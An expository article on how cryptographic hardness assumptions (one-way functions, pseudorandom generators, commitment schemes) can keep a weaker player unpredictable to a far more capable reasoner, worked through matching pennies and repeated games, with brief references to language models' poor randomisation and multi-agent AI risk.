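# Cryptographic hardness as a source of strategic opacity between unequal reasoners

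## Prediction, secrecy and computing limits in games

Matching pennies is a game for two players, Even and Odd. In each round, both secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ. Over many rounds, a player can win more by predicting the other's choices. If Even always predicts Odd's coin correctly, Odd loses 1 per round. If Odd instead flips the coin fairly and hides the result until both coins are shown, Even has a 50% chance of matching it with either choice, so Odd loses nothing on average.

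Cryptography, the study of how to keep information secret, gives Odd a way to stay unpredictable without being the better reasoner. It can hide some values from every practical computation, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. How well would this protect an AI system whose opponent is another AI with vastly more computing power?

Imperfect prediction also gives a player an advantage. If Even guesses Odd's coin correctly with probability 1/2 + δ, Even gains an average of (1/2 + δ) − (1/2 − δ) = 2δ per round. A guesser who is right 55 percent of the time therefore wins an average of 0.10 per round from Odd.

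A *mixed strategy* picks each action with a set probability. The *minimax value* of a zero-sum game, where each side's gain is the other's loss, is the highest average payoff a player can secure whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies it is 0. Karlin and Peres (2015) give a lopsided example in *Game Theory, Alive*. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and Chooser wins whatever is in the hand she picks. If Hider uses his left hand two times in three, Chooser averages 2/3 of a coin with either pick, and she can secure the same average by picking left two times in three. If Chooser could predict Hider's choice, he would do best to hide one coin every time and lose it. If Hider could predict Chooser's pick, she would win nothing. Unpredictability is therefore worth 1/3 of a coin per game to Hider and 2/3 to Chooser.

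These guarantees hold even when each player knows the other's mixed strategy, as long as the result of the random draw stays secret. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. An opponent gains nothing by learning these probabilities but wins every game by learning the robot's actual draw. *Strategic opacity* is an opponent's inability to predict a player's choice well enough to profit. The *predictor* is the player, or that player's algorithm, that tries to predict the other's choice.

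Players are bad at being unpredictable without a source of randomness. People who try to look random switch between heads and tails too often. In the 1950s, Hagelbarger and Shannon had machines for playing matching pennies, a Sequence Extrapolating Robot and a Mind-Reading Machine, which Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. Language models do no better than people. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, and none did so reliably without a random number tool. When Foster asked for equal odds over ten decisions and showed the models their own earlier choices, five of the six came close to an even split, but did so by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. The task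 had no opponent, but at matching-pennies stakes, someone who always bet on a switch would have gained between 0.6 and 0.98 a round against these five. With the tool, all six models followed the stated odds closely. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a similar contrast in rock-paper-scissors against bots that saw the full history of play. A language model's ordinary attempts at variety left biases that the bots could exploit, while choices that followed the odds protected it.

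Opacity matters outside parlour games because rivals act on guesses about each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists strategic uncertainty among the major causes of costly conflict, along with the inability to commit credibly to peace. A government that mistakes a neighbour's military exercise for the start of an invasion may strike first and begin a war that neither side wanted. Private information about strength and resolve makes such mistakes easier. Sources disagree about whether a much more capable AI would foresee the other side's choice. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes speculation that such a system could make a battlefield fully transparent or outreason human opponents in war and politics. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023)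 denies this in principle. It argues that command in war requires inferring the most likely explanation from scattered clues, whereas machine learning generalises from past cases, and that neither more data nor more computing power can close this gap. That argument concerns the narrow systems of its day, so it is weak evidence about much more capable ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* allows that AI could make fewer errors of judgement than people do and still face harder cooperation problems, much as adults can stop children fighting and yet fight among themselves. However, better judgement does not help anyone predict a secret, fair coin flip; the predictor would have to see the result or discover that the supposed coin flip was not random.

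### Three ways to exceed another reasoner

"More capable" can mean more computing power, better algorithms or more information about the opponent, and a hidden choice is much safer against some of these advantages than others. Suppose Odd computes a long sequence of heads and tails from a *seed*, a short, secret, truly random string.

An opponent with more computing power can run Odd's procedure on every possible seed and discard those that disagree with the coins so far. A 40-bit seed has about a trillion possible values, which is not many for a modern machine. Odd can respond by using a longer seed, since each extra bit doubles the opponent's search and adds almost nothing to Odd's own work.

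A better algorithm is more dangerous, because a longer seed may not protect against it. Suppose Odd generates each whole number by multiplying the previous one by a secret number, adding a second secret number, and keeping the remainder after division by a publicly known number. Trying every possible pair of secrets could take impractically long. But an opponent who sees three consecutive outputs has two linear equations in two unknowns, and can usually solve them with school algebra. Making the secrets ten times longer barely slows the algebra.

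An opponent with more information can do without a fast computer or clever mathematics. It might read the seed out of Odd's memory, or it might have watched Odd for years and know habits that Odd does not. AI players are especially exposed because their source code determines their behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues study a player who can give up some of its payoff to simulate an AI agent before meeting it. Cryptographers plan for this kind of exposure by assuming that the opponent has the code and keeping only the seed secret. A player who simulates the agent with the code but not the seed should learn only the probability of each move.

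One advantage can lead to another. A player with more computing power may use it for mathematical research and find a better algorithm, which may then recover the seed from past moves. Each advantage still requires a different defence. A longer seed protects against raw computing power, but only the true difficulty of the underlying problem protects against better algorithms, and mathematical difficulty gives no protection if the seed is stolen.

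### The cryptographer's terms

Cryptographers state their guarantees relative to a *security parameter*, n, which sets how hard a scheme is to break. It is roughly the key length, so a cipher with 128-bit keys has n = 128. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in n. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it is efficient, while trying all 2ⁿ keys is not.

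An algorithm's *advantage* is how much better than blind guessing it does at predicting a bit or telling two cases apart. A predictor that calls Odd's coin correctly 51 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.01 and an expected gain of 0.02 a round. An advantage is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Over n¹⁰ rounds, which is still a polynomial number, an advantage of 1/n¹⁰ gives an expected gain of 2. Negligibility describes what happens as n grows, so it does not by itself determine how safe a particular 128-bit key is.

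Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm tells them apart with more than negligible advantage. Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, write the condition for two random strings X and Y as

|Pr[C(X) = 1] − Pr[C(Y) = 1]| < 1/nᶜ

for every efficient test C, every constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large n. (Their tests are families of logic circuits whose size is polynomial in n.) Encryptions of the words "advance" and "retreat" under a good cipher satisfy it, because nobody without the key can feasibly sort the one from the other.

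A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplication of two large random primes is a standard candidate. A computer can find the product almost instantly, but nobody has published an efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a seed into a longer string that is indistinguishable from random, as when Odd turns 256 random bits into a million heads-or-tails calls. An efficient way to predict the next call would also be a way to tell the string from coin flips, so no efficient predictor exists if the generator is sound. A *pseudorandom function* is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Odd could apply one to the number 5,000 to get the coin for round 5,000 without computing the earlier coins.

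A *commitment scheme* lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later. Two people can settle a dispute by telephone if one commits to "heads" or "tails", the other flips a coin and reports the result, and the first then opens the commitment. The scheme has to be *hiding*, so that the receiver cannot read the value early, and *binding*, so that the sender cannot change it after hearing how the coin fell. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators, pseudorandom functions and commitment schemes from any one-way function, so all three require only the assumption that one-way functions exist.

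### Secrecy with and without a hardness assumption

The *one-time pad* needs no such assumption. Sender and receiver share a string of truly random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips every message bit that lines up with a 1 in the pad. Suppose the message is a single bit, with 0 for "retreat" and 1 for "advance". An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 knows that the sender meant either "advance" with a pad bit of 0 or "retreat" with a pad bit of 1. Since the two pad bits were equally likely, the intercepted signal doesn't change the eavesdropper's odds for either message. With longer messages, an eavesdropper who tries every pad recovers every possible message of that length and can't tell which is real. Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that this secrecy holds even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. The drawback is that the pad must be as long as everything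 it protects, and nobody may use it twice.

Odd can get the same protection by flipping a fair coin each round, because no predictor can then expect to do better than break even. A player needs no cryptography if they have a private physical source of randomness and only have to move at the same time as the opponent. Cryptographic hardness matters when random bits run short, or when the opponent holds something computed from the choice, such as a commitment, before the choice takes effect.

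Budinich and Fortnow describe how an opponent with unlimited computation can beat a player who stretches too few random bits over too many rounds. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce, crosses out those that don't match the moves so far, and bets each round on the most common next move among the rest. Every wrong bet removes at least half of the list, so against a 128-bit seed the opponent can be wrong at most 128 times, however long the game lasts. The player's only protection is that the list starts with up to 2¹²⁸ entries and there is no shortcut to searching it. Similarly, no commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because a receiver with unlimited computation could try every possible opening of a perfectly binding commitment until one fitted.

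The statement that no shortcut exists is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Whether P differs from NP is still an open question.

### Four views

There are four main views on whether cryptographic hardness can keep a player opaque to a far stronger reasoner. The first is that a sound scheme, if its assumptions are true, hides a choice from every efficient predictor, including those far more capable than the player. The second is that the assumptions are the weak point, since a better reasoner may find an efficient algorithm for a problem that people thought hard. The third is that hiding the random bits does not hide the strategy, so an opponent can still exploit the probabilities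 a player sets and the occasions when it does not randomize. The fourth is that the same methods let rivals credibly reveal their choices, which may be more useful to them than concealment. Some of these views have been stated by people who hold them, while others are conclusions drawn from a body of results that nobody has put forward as a position.

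## View one: hardness hides a choice from every efficient predictor

Nobody can list all the methods a far better reasoner might use, so a defence that blocks known methods one at a time may fail against it. Cryptographers faced the same problem with human attackers. In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) points out that an attacker starts work after the designer has finished and will try things the designer did not foresee. He concludes that a designer can justify assumptions about the attacker's computing ability but not about its strategy. Cryptographic guarantees therefore take the form "for every efficient algorithm, the advantage is negligible". The first view relies on the word "every", because it extends the guarantee to any predictor whose behaviour an efficient algorithm could reproduce, however original the predictor's reasoning.

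The definitions allow the opponent more computation than Odd. Odd's procedure must run within a fixed and preferably small polynomial number of steps, such as n², while the opponent may take n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ steps and must still fail once n is large enough. Goldreich adds that polynomial time is only a convention, and that the theory also works if the opponent is allowed super-polynomial time. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* notes that the definitions also make sense with a narrower gap, where "easy" means linear time and "hard" means quadratic time, although some of the proofs may no longer hold.

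Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, model the opponent as a family of logic circuits, one for each n, and limit the number of gates but not the work of finding the circuits. If a company spent a century of computing time training a predictor, only the size of the finished predictor would matter. Protecting against such preparation requires the stronger assumption that no small circuit solves the underlying problem, whether or not anyone could find one.

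Blum and Micali also explain what "random" can mean when predictors differ in ability. They imagine a man betting on a fair coin. He wins half the time whether he bets before the toss or while the coin is spinning. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before he can start a calculation. But with a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed and momentum, he might win 51 percent of the time. The toss is the same in each case, so its randomness depends on the computing resources of the person betting. A pseudorandom generator is meant to be as unpredictable as a fair coin to anyone with polynomial computing resources.

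### From a telephone call to pseudorandom bits

The theory grew out of games between people who could not see each other. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product N. Alice picks a random number x below N and sends Bob the remainder when x² is divided by N. Four numbers below N, including x, give this remainder. Their Jacobi symbols, which are quick to compute, are +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the symbol of x, Alice reveals x, and both can check whether he was right.

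A small example shows why neither Alice nor Bob can cheat. Let N be 21, which is 3 × 7, and suppose Alice sends 4. Her number was 2, 5, 16 or 19, since the squares of all four leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The label is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob can only guess the label, even with unlimited computing power, because Alice would have sent the same message in every case. Alice could change her answer only if she knew a number with each label, such as 2 and 5. Their difference is 3 and their sum is 7, which are the secret factors of N. With large primes, cheating would give Alice a way to factor N.

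Bob might try to send an N for which all four numbers share a label. To test for this, Blum has Alice make Bob produce numbers with labels she chooses 80 times. A dishonest Bob would pass with probability 1/2⁸⁰. Blum also bars both sides from taking a dispute to court more than five years after Bob publishes N, because Blum did not expect the factors to stay hidden for longer. If someone found the factors later, Alice could cheat, but Bob would learn nothing about her choice from the discovery.

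Poker by telephone is harder, because a player has to hide every detail of a card. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, observed that a function can be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. For a suitable number g and a large prime p, people believe that the remainder of gˣ after division by p hides x, yet anyone can quickly tell from it whether x is even. If Odd had used an even x for heads and an odd x for tails, Even would learn the choice. If Odd had instead encrypted the choice with a public rule that uses no randomness, Even could encrypt "heads" and "tails" and see which result matches Odd's message.

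Goldwasser and Micali therefore encrypted each bit with fresh random choices, so that both 0 and 1 have many possible encodings. They required that anything an opponent can efficiently compute about a message from its encryption could also be efficiently computed without it. They proved that their scheme meets this standard if a certain problem in number theory is hard. The proof holds for messages with any probability distribution, so it covers a Hider who favors one hand. If an opponent knows that Hider uses his left hand two times in three, seeing the encrypted choice tells the opponent nothing more about which hand he is using this time.

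Blum and Micali studied long sequences instead of single messages. Their generator starts with a random value, applies a function f repeatedly, and takes one bit from each result. It outputs these bits in reverse order, so predicting the next bit means working backwards through f. For f they used the function gˣ. Each bit answers a yes-or-no question about x, chosen so that the answer is as hard to guess as x is to find. Whether x is even would be a bad choice of question. Anyone who could efficiently predict the next bit with a non-negligible advantage could therefore efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x from gˣ.

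They contrast this with the older multiply-and-add method. Its output can look well mixed if the numbers are well chosen, but an opponent can reconstruct the sequence even when the divisor is also secret.

### One test that covers all the others

Failure to predict the next bit might seem a weak sign of randomness, because an opponent might notice a faint pattern spread over a million bits, or learn some of Odd's later moves and work backwards. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* gives the example of someone who encrypts letters that always open with "Dear" and close with "Sincerely". An eavesdropper can work out the first and last parts of the pad from those words, but the middle must stay unpredictable.

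Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test if and only if it passes the next-bit test, meaning that no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit with more than negligible advantage. The output of such a generator is computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. Reyzin points out that this theorem isn't in Yao's 1982 paper, though people usually credit it to that paper. Yao was still asking there whether Blum and Micali's generator would pass every test. According to Reyzin, he found the proof later and never published it.

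One half of the proof is short, since any successful predictor also serves as a test.

The other half turns any successful test into a predictor. It uses a *hybrid argument*, a technique that Goldreich traces to Goldwasser and Micali. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on m bits from the generator than on m coin flips, and that the difference in probability is e. (If it outputs 1 less often, swap its answers.) Now imagine a row of m + 1 strings. The first consists entirely of coin flips. The next has one bit from the generator followed by coin flips, the one after it has two, and so on until the last string comes entirely from the generator. Let pᵢ be the probability that the test outputs 1 on the string with i generator bits. This probability rises by e over the m steps from p₀ to pₘ, so at least one step must raise it by e/m or more:

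pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ ≥ e/m

At this step, the predictor takes the first i bits of the generator's output, guesses the next bit by flipping a coin, fills the rest of the string with coin flips, and runs the test on the result. If the test outputs 1, the predictor keeps its guess. Otherwise, it switches to the opposite bit.

To see how often this works, consider the two possible guesses. When the guess is right, the string contains i + 1 generator bits, so the test outputs 1 with probability pᵢ₊₁. Call the probability w when the guess is wrong. A coin flip in that position is right half the time, so pᵢ is the average of pᵢ₊₁ and w, which gives w = 2pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁. The predictor is correct if its guess was right and the test outputs 1, or if its guess was wrong and the test outputs 0. The probability of this is

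½pᵢ₊₁ + ½(1 − w) = ½ + pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ ≥ ½ + e/m

The predictor can pick a step at random and still have an average success of ½ + e/m, because the m steps add up to e.

Since m is polynomial in n, dividing by m cannot make a non-negligible advantage negligible, but at a fixed key length the division matters. If no predictor of a million-bit sequence has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, the theorem limits the advantage of the corresponding tests to about a million times that, or roughly one in a trillion.

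The theorem makes the guarantee much broader. Suppose Even learns all of Odd's coins except one. A method for predicting the missing coin from the others would also be a test, so no efficient method exists if the generator is sound. The order of the bits doesn't matter either. Reyzin notes that Blum and Micali's generator therefore doesn't have to output its bits backwards, so Odd can produce them during the game without deciding the game's length in advance.

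### Building generators and functions from any one-way function

Blum and Micali's generator is useless if someone finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms. But Odd doesn't have to rely on that problem or any other particular one, because Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) proved in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

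The first step is to find a single well-hidden bit. Take any one-way function f and a random input x, and publish f(x) together with a second random string r of the same length as x. The string r selects some of the bits of x, and the hidden bit is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 0110, then r selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so the hidden bit is 1. Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient algorithm can guess the hidden bit from f(x) and r with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

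Their proof shows how to recover x from any good guesser. Suppose that, for a given x, the guesser is right for comfortably more than three-quarters of the possible strings r. To find the fifth bit of x, we can ask the guesser about some r and then about the same r with its fifth bit changed. If both answers are right, they differ exactly when the fifth bit of x is 1. Both answers are right more than half the time, so repeating this with many strings and taking the majority reveals the bit. The same method recovers the other bits.

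A guesser that is right only slightly more than half the time makes this harder, since asking two questions doubles the chance of an error. In the solution Goldreich explains, one picks ten random strings and guesses their ten answers. Combining the strings in every possible way gives 1,023 strings, and the ten guesses determine all of their answers, so the guesser has to supply only one answer of each pair. There are only 1,024 possible sets of ten guesses, so it is practical to try them all. Weaker guessers need more strings, but the number grows only logarithmically.

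A generator is easy to build if f is a *one-way permutation*, a one-way function that sends each n-bit string to a different n-bit string. A random x then gives a random f(x), and appending the hidden bit makes the output one bit longer than the input. To get a longer string, Odd can output the extra bit, use the rest as the next seed, and repeat. The resulting string is still pseudorandom, by another hybrid argument.

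Other one-way functions may produce some outputs far more often than others, and removing this unevenness can require a very long seed. *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* (Holenstein) reports that the construction of Håstad and colleagues needs a seed of order n⁸ bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2⁵⁶ bits for a 128-bit function, or about nine petabytes. *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* (Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, 2013) gives a simpler and more efficient construction. In practice, designers directly use ciphers and hash functions that they believe to be secure.

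The theorem still matters to the first view because it means that a breakthrough against one problem does not refute the view. An opponent would have to defeat every candidate one-way function to rule out secure generators. However, the theorem does not tell Odd which candidates are sound. Odd can hedge by running several generators from independent seeds and combining their outputs bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The result is pseudorandom if at least one of the generators is sound. It is never truly random, but Levin notes in the abstract of *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that a test can tell the difference only with an unrealistic amount of time, such as a search through every seed would take.

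Odd may also want a coin for each situation that could arise, rather than a single long sequence. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built pseudorandom functions for this purpose in *How to Construct Random Functions*. Their construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Each bit of the input selects half of the generator's output, left for 0 and right for 1, and that half becomes the seed for the next run. For the input 101, Odd runs the generator on the secret key and keeps the right half, runs it on that half and keeps the left, then runs it once more and keeps the right, which is the function's value. A 128-bit input takes only 128 runs, although a table of the function's values at all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs would be too large to store.

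The guarantee holds even if the opponent chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. So Even can put Odd in polynomially many situations and still be unable to predict Odd's response to a new one. The same input always gives the same output, but Odd can include the round number in the input to stay unpredictable when a situation recurs.

### A commitment built from a generator

In 1991 Moni Naor showed how to build a commitment scheme from any pseudorandom generator. Let G be a generator that stretches an n-bit seed to 3n bits. To commit to a single bit:

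1. The receiver picks a random string r of 3n bits and sends it to the sender.
2. The sender picks a random seed s of n bits and computes G(s).
3. To commit to 0, the sender replies with G(s). To commit to 1, the sender replies with G(s) XOR r.
4. To open the commitment, the sender reveals s. The receiver computes G(s) and checks whether the earlier reply was G(s) or G(s) XOR r.

A sender who wants to change the bit later needs two seeds, s and s′, one for each way of opening the same reply. This requires G(s) = G(s′) XOR r, or equivalently G(s) XOR G(s′) = r. There are 2ⁿ choices for each seed, so at most 2²ⁿ pairs, and each pair works for exactly one value of r. The receiver chose r from 2³ⁿ possibilities. The probability that any suitable pair exists is therefore at most

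2²ⁿ / 2³ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ

With two-bit seeds and six-bit outputs, for example, there are 16 pairs of seeds and 64 possible values of r, so at most a quarter of those values allow cheating. With 128-bit seeds the fraction is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. This bound comes only from counting strings, so it holds regardless of the sender's intelligence or computing power. If r is one of the safe values, there is no suitable pair of seeds to find.

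Hiding depends on the generator G. If the sender used a truly random string instead of G(s), the reply would be equally random with or without the XOR, and the receiver would learn nothing. If an efficient receiver could tell commitments to 0 from commitments to 1 with advantage a, it could tell at least one of the two kinds from a truly random string with advantage at least a/2, and so could distinguish G's output from random. A receiver with unlimited computation can run G on all 2ⁿ seeds and check whether any output equals the reply or the reply XOR r. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* therefore places Naor's scheme in a model with a bounded receiver and an unbounded sender.

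### Choosing which half is unconditional

No commitment scheme is secure against unlimited computation by both players, but they can choose which player's computation could break it. This choice is very useful when one player has more computing power than the other.

Suppose Odd is the weaker reasoner and has to commit to a choice before a much stronger Even moves. Odd should use a *statistically hiding* commitment, in which the messages have almost exactly the same distribution whichever bit Odd chose. Even learns essentially nothing from them, whatever algorithm it uses and however long it runs. Only binding, which stops Odd from changing its choice later, relies on a hard problem, so that problem only has to be too hard for Odd. Blum's telephone protocol already has this property, since Bob knows the factors of N and still cannot tell which number Alice picked.

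*Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation* (Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 1998) showed how to do this without relying on factoring or any other specific algebraic problem. Odd picks a random n-bit string x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way permutation f, and keeps both secret. Next, Even asks n − 1 questions about y, one at a time. Each question names some bits of y, and Odd answers whether their sum is odd or even. No answer can be worked out from earlier ones, so exactly two candidates for y remain. If y is 101, for instance, Even might ask about the first two bits and then the last two. Both sums are odd, which leaves 010 and 101.

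Odd sends a final bit, which equals Odd's choice if the real y is the smaller candidate and the opposite if y is the larger. Even cannot decode it, because both candidates are equally likely to be y. Inverting f doesn't help, since each candidate has its own valid x. To open the commitment, Odd reveals the choice and x, and Even checks that they fit the conversation.

To cheat, Odd would also need a valid x for the other candidate. Asking the questions one at a time prevents this. If Odd saw them all before settling on y, Odd might find two values of x that give the same answers. Naor and colleagues prove that when Odd has to answer each question before seeing the next, any efficient method of cheating with non-negligible probability would yield an efficient method of inverting f.

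The two kinds of commitment also differ in how long the hard problem must stay unsolved. With a statistically hiding scheme, a sender who wants to cheat has to solve it before opening the commitment. Naor and colleagues remark that current knowledge can support a claim that nobody will break a scheme in the next ten minutes, but that it may be unreasonable to assume nobody ever will. With a scheme that hides a choice only computationally, an opponent can store the messages and try again a century later with better mathematics. This matters for plans that Odd never intends to reveal, but not for a coin that Odd reveals a minute later.

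If the stronger player commits, the players should instead use a *statistically binding* scheme such as Naor's. The strong sender cannot change the bit, because there is almost certainly no second valid seed. The weak receiver cannot read the bit unless it can break the generator, so again the problem only has to be too hard for the weaker player.

Both kinds require only that one-way functions exist, but they differ in how much interaction they need. Naor's commitment takes one message in each direction. *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) showed that any one-way function also suffices for statistical hiding. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2020) reached the same result by a different method, based on the idea that an interaction may have many valid continuations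 even though an efficient sender can produce only a few of them.

The number of messages in such schemes grows with n. *Distributional Collision Resistance Beyond One-Way Functions* explains that no construction can keep this number constant if it treats the one-way function as a black box, running it without using any details of how it works. A constant number is possible under a stronger assumption about hash functions, which turn long inputs into short outputs. The assumption is roughly that no efficient algorithm can produce random pairs of inputs that share an output. A weak player who wants secrecy from an unlimited opponent must therefore either exchange more messages or rely on a stronger assumption.

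In matching pennies at a distance, Odd can commit before Even announces heads or tails. If the scheme is statistically hiding, Even's greater computing power does not help Even read the commitment. Odd could still refuse to open it after seeing Even's call. Blum deals with this by having the players sign their messages, so that a judge can enforce completion; a simpler rule would count a refusal as a loss. Binding can also fail if Odd has access to a machine as powerful as Even's.

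Statistical hiding also depends on a supply of truly random bits. A commitment hides a choice that Odd has already made, but it does not make the choice hard to predict. If Odd always alternates between heads and tails, Even can predict the next choice without reading the commitment. Hiding a single coin also uses random bits, at least n for the string x in the protocol of Naor and colleagues. If Odd computes these bits from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator, an unlimited Even can search for the seed, so Odd's choice is hidden only from efficient opponents, and only if the generator is sound.

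## What a hidden seed achieves in repeated games

If Odd flips a fair coin in each of a million rounds of matching pennies, Even wins nothing on average. But if Odd must generate all million moves from only 128 random bits, Even's average winnings depend on how much Even can compute.

An Even with unlimited computation would win almost every round by listing Odd's possible sequences and betting with the majority of those that still fit, as described earlier. Budinich and Fortnow calculate this strategy's winnings. Suppose a fraction p of the remaining sequences share the most common next move, so p is at least 1/2. Even expects to win 2p − 1 in that round. Seeing Odd's move also lets Even cross out sequences, which gives it at least 2(1 − p) bits of information about the seed on average. The winnings and the information so gained total at least 1 per round. Since the seed holds only 128 bits,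 Even expects to win at least n − 128 over n rounds. Odd would do no worse by using the 128 bits as coin flips and then playing heads forever.

### A limit on what an efficient opponent can win

A good generator helps Odd far more when the opponent has limited computation. Budinich and Fortnow's proof turns any winning strategy for Even into a test of the generator. Let g be Even's expected gain in one round, say round 500. The test takes a string of n bits and simulates a game in which Odd plays those bits in order and Even follows its strategy. It outputs 1 if Even wins round 500.

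If the string consists of coin flips, Even wins that round with probability exactly 1/2, because the earlier moves carry no information about the next one. If the string comes from the generator, Even wins with probability (1 + g)/2, since winning 1 that often and losing 1 otherwise gives an average of g. The test's advantage is therefore

(1 + g)/2 − 1/2 = g/2

Suppose no test that Even could afford to run has an advantage above e. Then Even gains at most 2e in any round, and at most 2ne over all n rounds. For 2²⁰ rounds, or about a million, and e = 2⁻⁸⁰, the limit is

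2 × 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁹

which is less than two billionths of a billionth of a coin.

This is a limit on Even's average winnings. Through luck alone, Even could easily finish a million fair rounds a thousand coins ahead or behind. The probability that Even finishes at least 1,000 ahead can differ by at most e between the generator and fair coins, because checking for that outcome is also a test.

The argument also works for other zero-sum games if Odd uses the generator's bits to pick moves with the minimax probabilities. The factor of 2 then becomes the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. 128 fair bits cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3, but they can come within 2⁻¹²⁸ of it.

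If both players use generators, neither can gain much by switching to another efficient strategy, so the pair of strategies is a near-equilibrium. (In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain anything by switching alone.) Budinich and Fortnow prove that, for polynomial-time players in a game of n rounds, one-way functions exist if and only if, for every d > 0, there are near-equilibria in which each player uses only nᵈ random bits. The gain from switching can be smaller than one over any chosen polynomial in n. With a million rounds, 128 bits corresponds to a d of about 0.35.

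### Prediction without one-way functions

The "only if" half of the theorem means that a short seed cannot protect Odd if one-way functions do not exist. The function that turns Odd's seed into Odd's first 500 moves is easy to compute, so without one-way functions, Even can efficiently sample seeds nearly uniformly at random from all those that fit the moves. Even can draw many such seeds, run Odd's procedure one move further with each, and bet on the majority. If three-quarters of the fitting seeds give heads next, Even wins that bet about three times in four, for an average gain of about 0.50. If Even had unlimited computing power, it could find the same majority by listing every seed instead of sampling.

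Budinich and Fortnow's argument relies on Yao's theorem, which implies that if no pseudorandom generators exist, some efficient predictor must do noticeably better than chance against any strategy that uses few random bits. Their proof assumes that the predictor has the same fixed advantage in every round, but Yao's theorem guarantees a non-negligible advantage in only one. One round is enough to break the equilibrium, because Even can flip a fair coin in the others, but Even's guaranteed gain is much smaller than it would be with an advantage in every round.

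In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) extend the result to all zero-sum games in which neither player has a move that is never worse than the alternatives. They also let Odd's moves depend on Even's. They assume that every efficiently computable function is easy to invert at all large input lengths, which is slightly stronger than assuming that no one-way functions exist.

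In the proof, Even plays its minimax strategy while running a learning algorithm that Naor and Rothblum developed to study impersonation. The algorithm learns enough about someone's secret from their behaviour to predict their next action. This takes a number of rounds proportional to the length of Odd's seed. Even then plays the best reply to the prediction and expects to gain a constant c that depends on the game.

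The proof guarantees this gain in only one round, so the guaranteed average over n rounds is c/n. In a million rounds of matching pennies, the guaranteed total is at most one coin, while an Even player with unlimited computation would win almost a million. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient Even player could gain a constant amount per round from an opponent with few random bits, even in matching pennies.

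The difficulty seems to come from opponents who react, since Even's bets may then change the behaviour it is trying to learn. An Odd who only reads moves from a generator does not react, so Even could repeat the seed-sampling method every round. This Odd would probably lose nearly every round if one-way functions did not exist.

### Equilibrium for players with limited computation

The usual definition of equilibrium assumes that players can find their best reply however hard the calculation is. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, show why this does not suit cryptography. In their example, Alice picks a secret string x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. Bob wins 1 if he names x and loses 1 otherwise. Bob wins in every ordinary Nash equilibrium, because a correct answer always exists, but if he can run only efficient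 algorithms, he almost always loses.

In a *computational Nash equilibrium*, which Dodis, Halevi and Rabin introduced in 2000, no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy. Alice choosing x at random and Bob guessing at random is one such equilibrium. The definition has to allow negligible gains because there is often no best polynomial-time strategy. If Bob's program tries a million values of x, a slightly slower one could try one more. The definition also has to cover a sequence of games, one for each value of n, because "polynomial time" has no meaning for a single game of fixed size.

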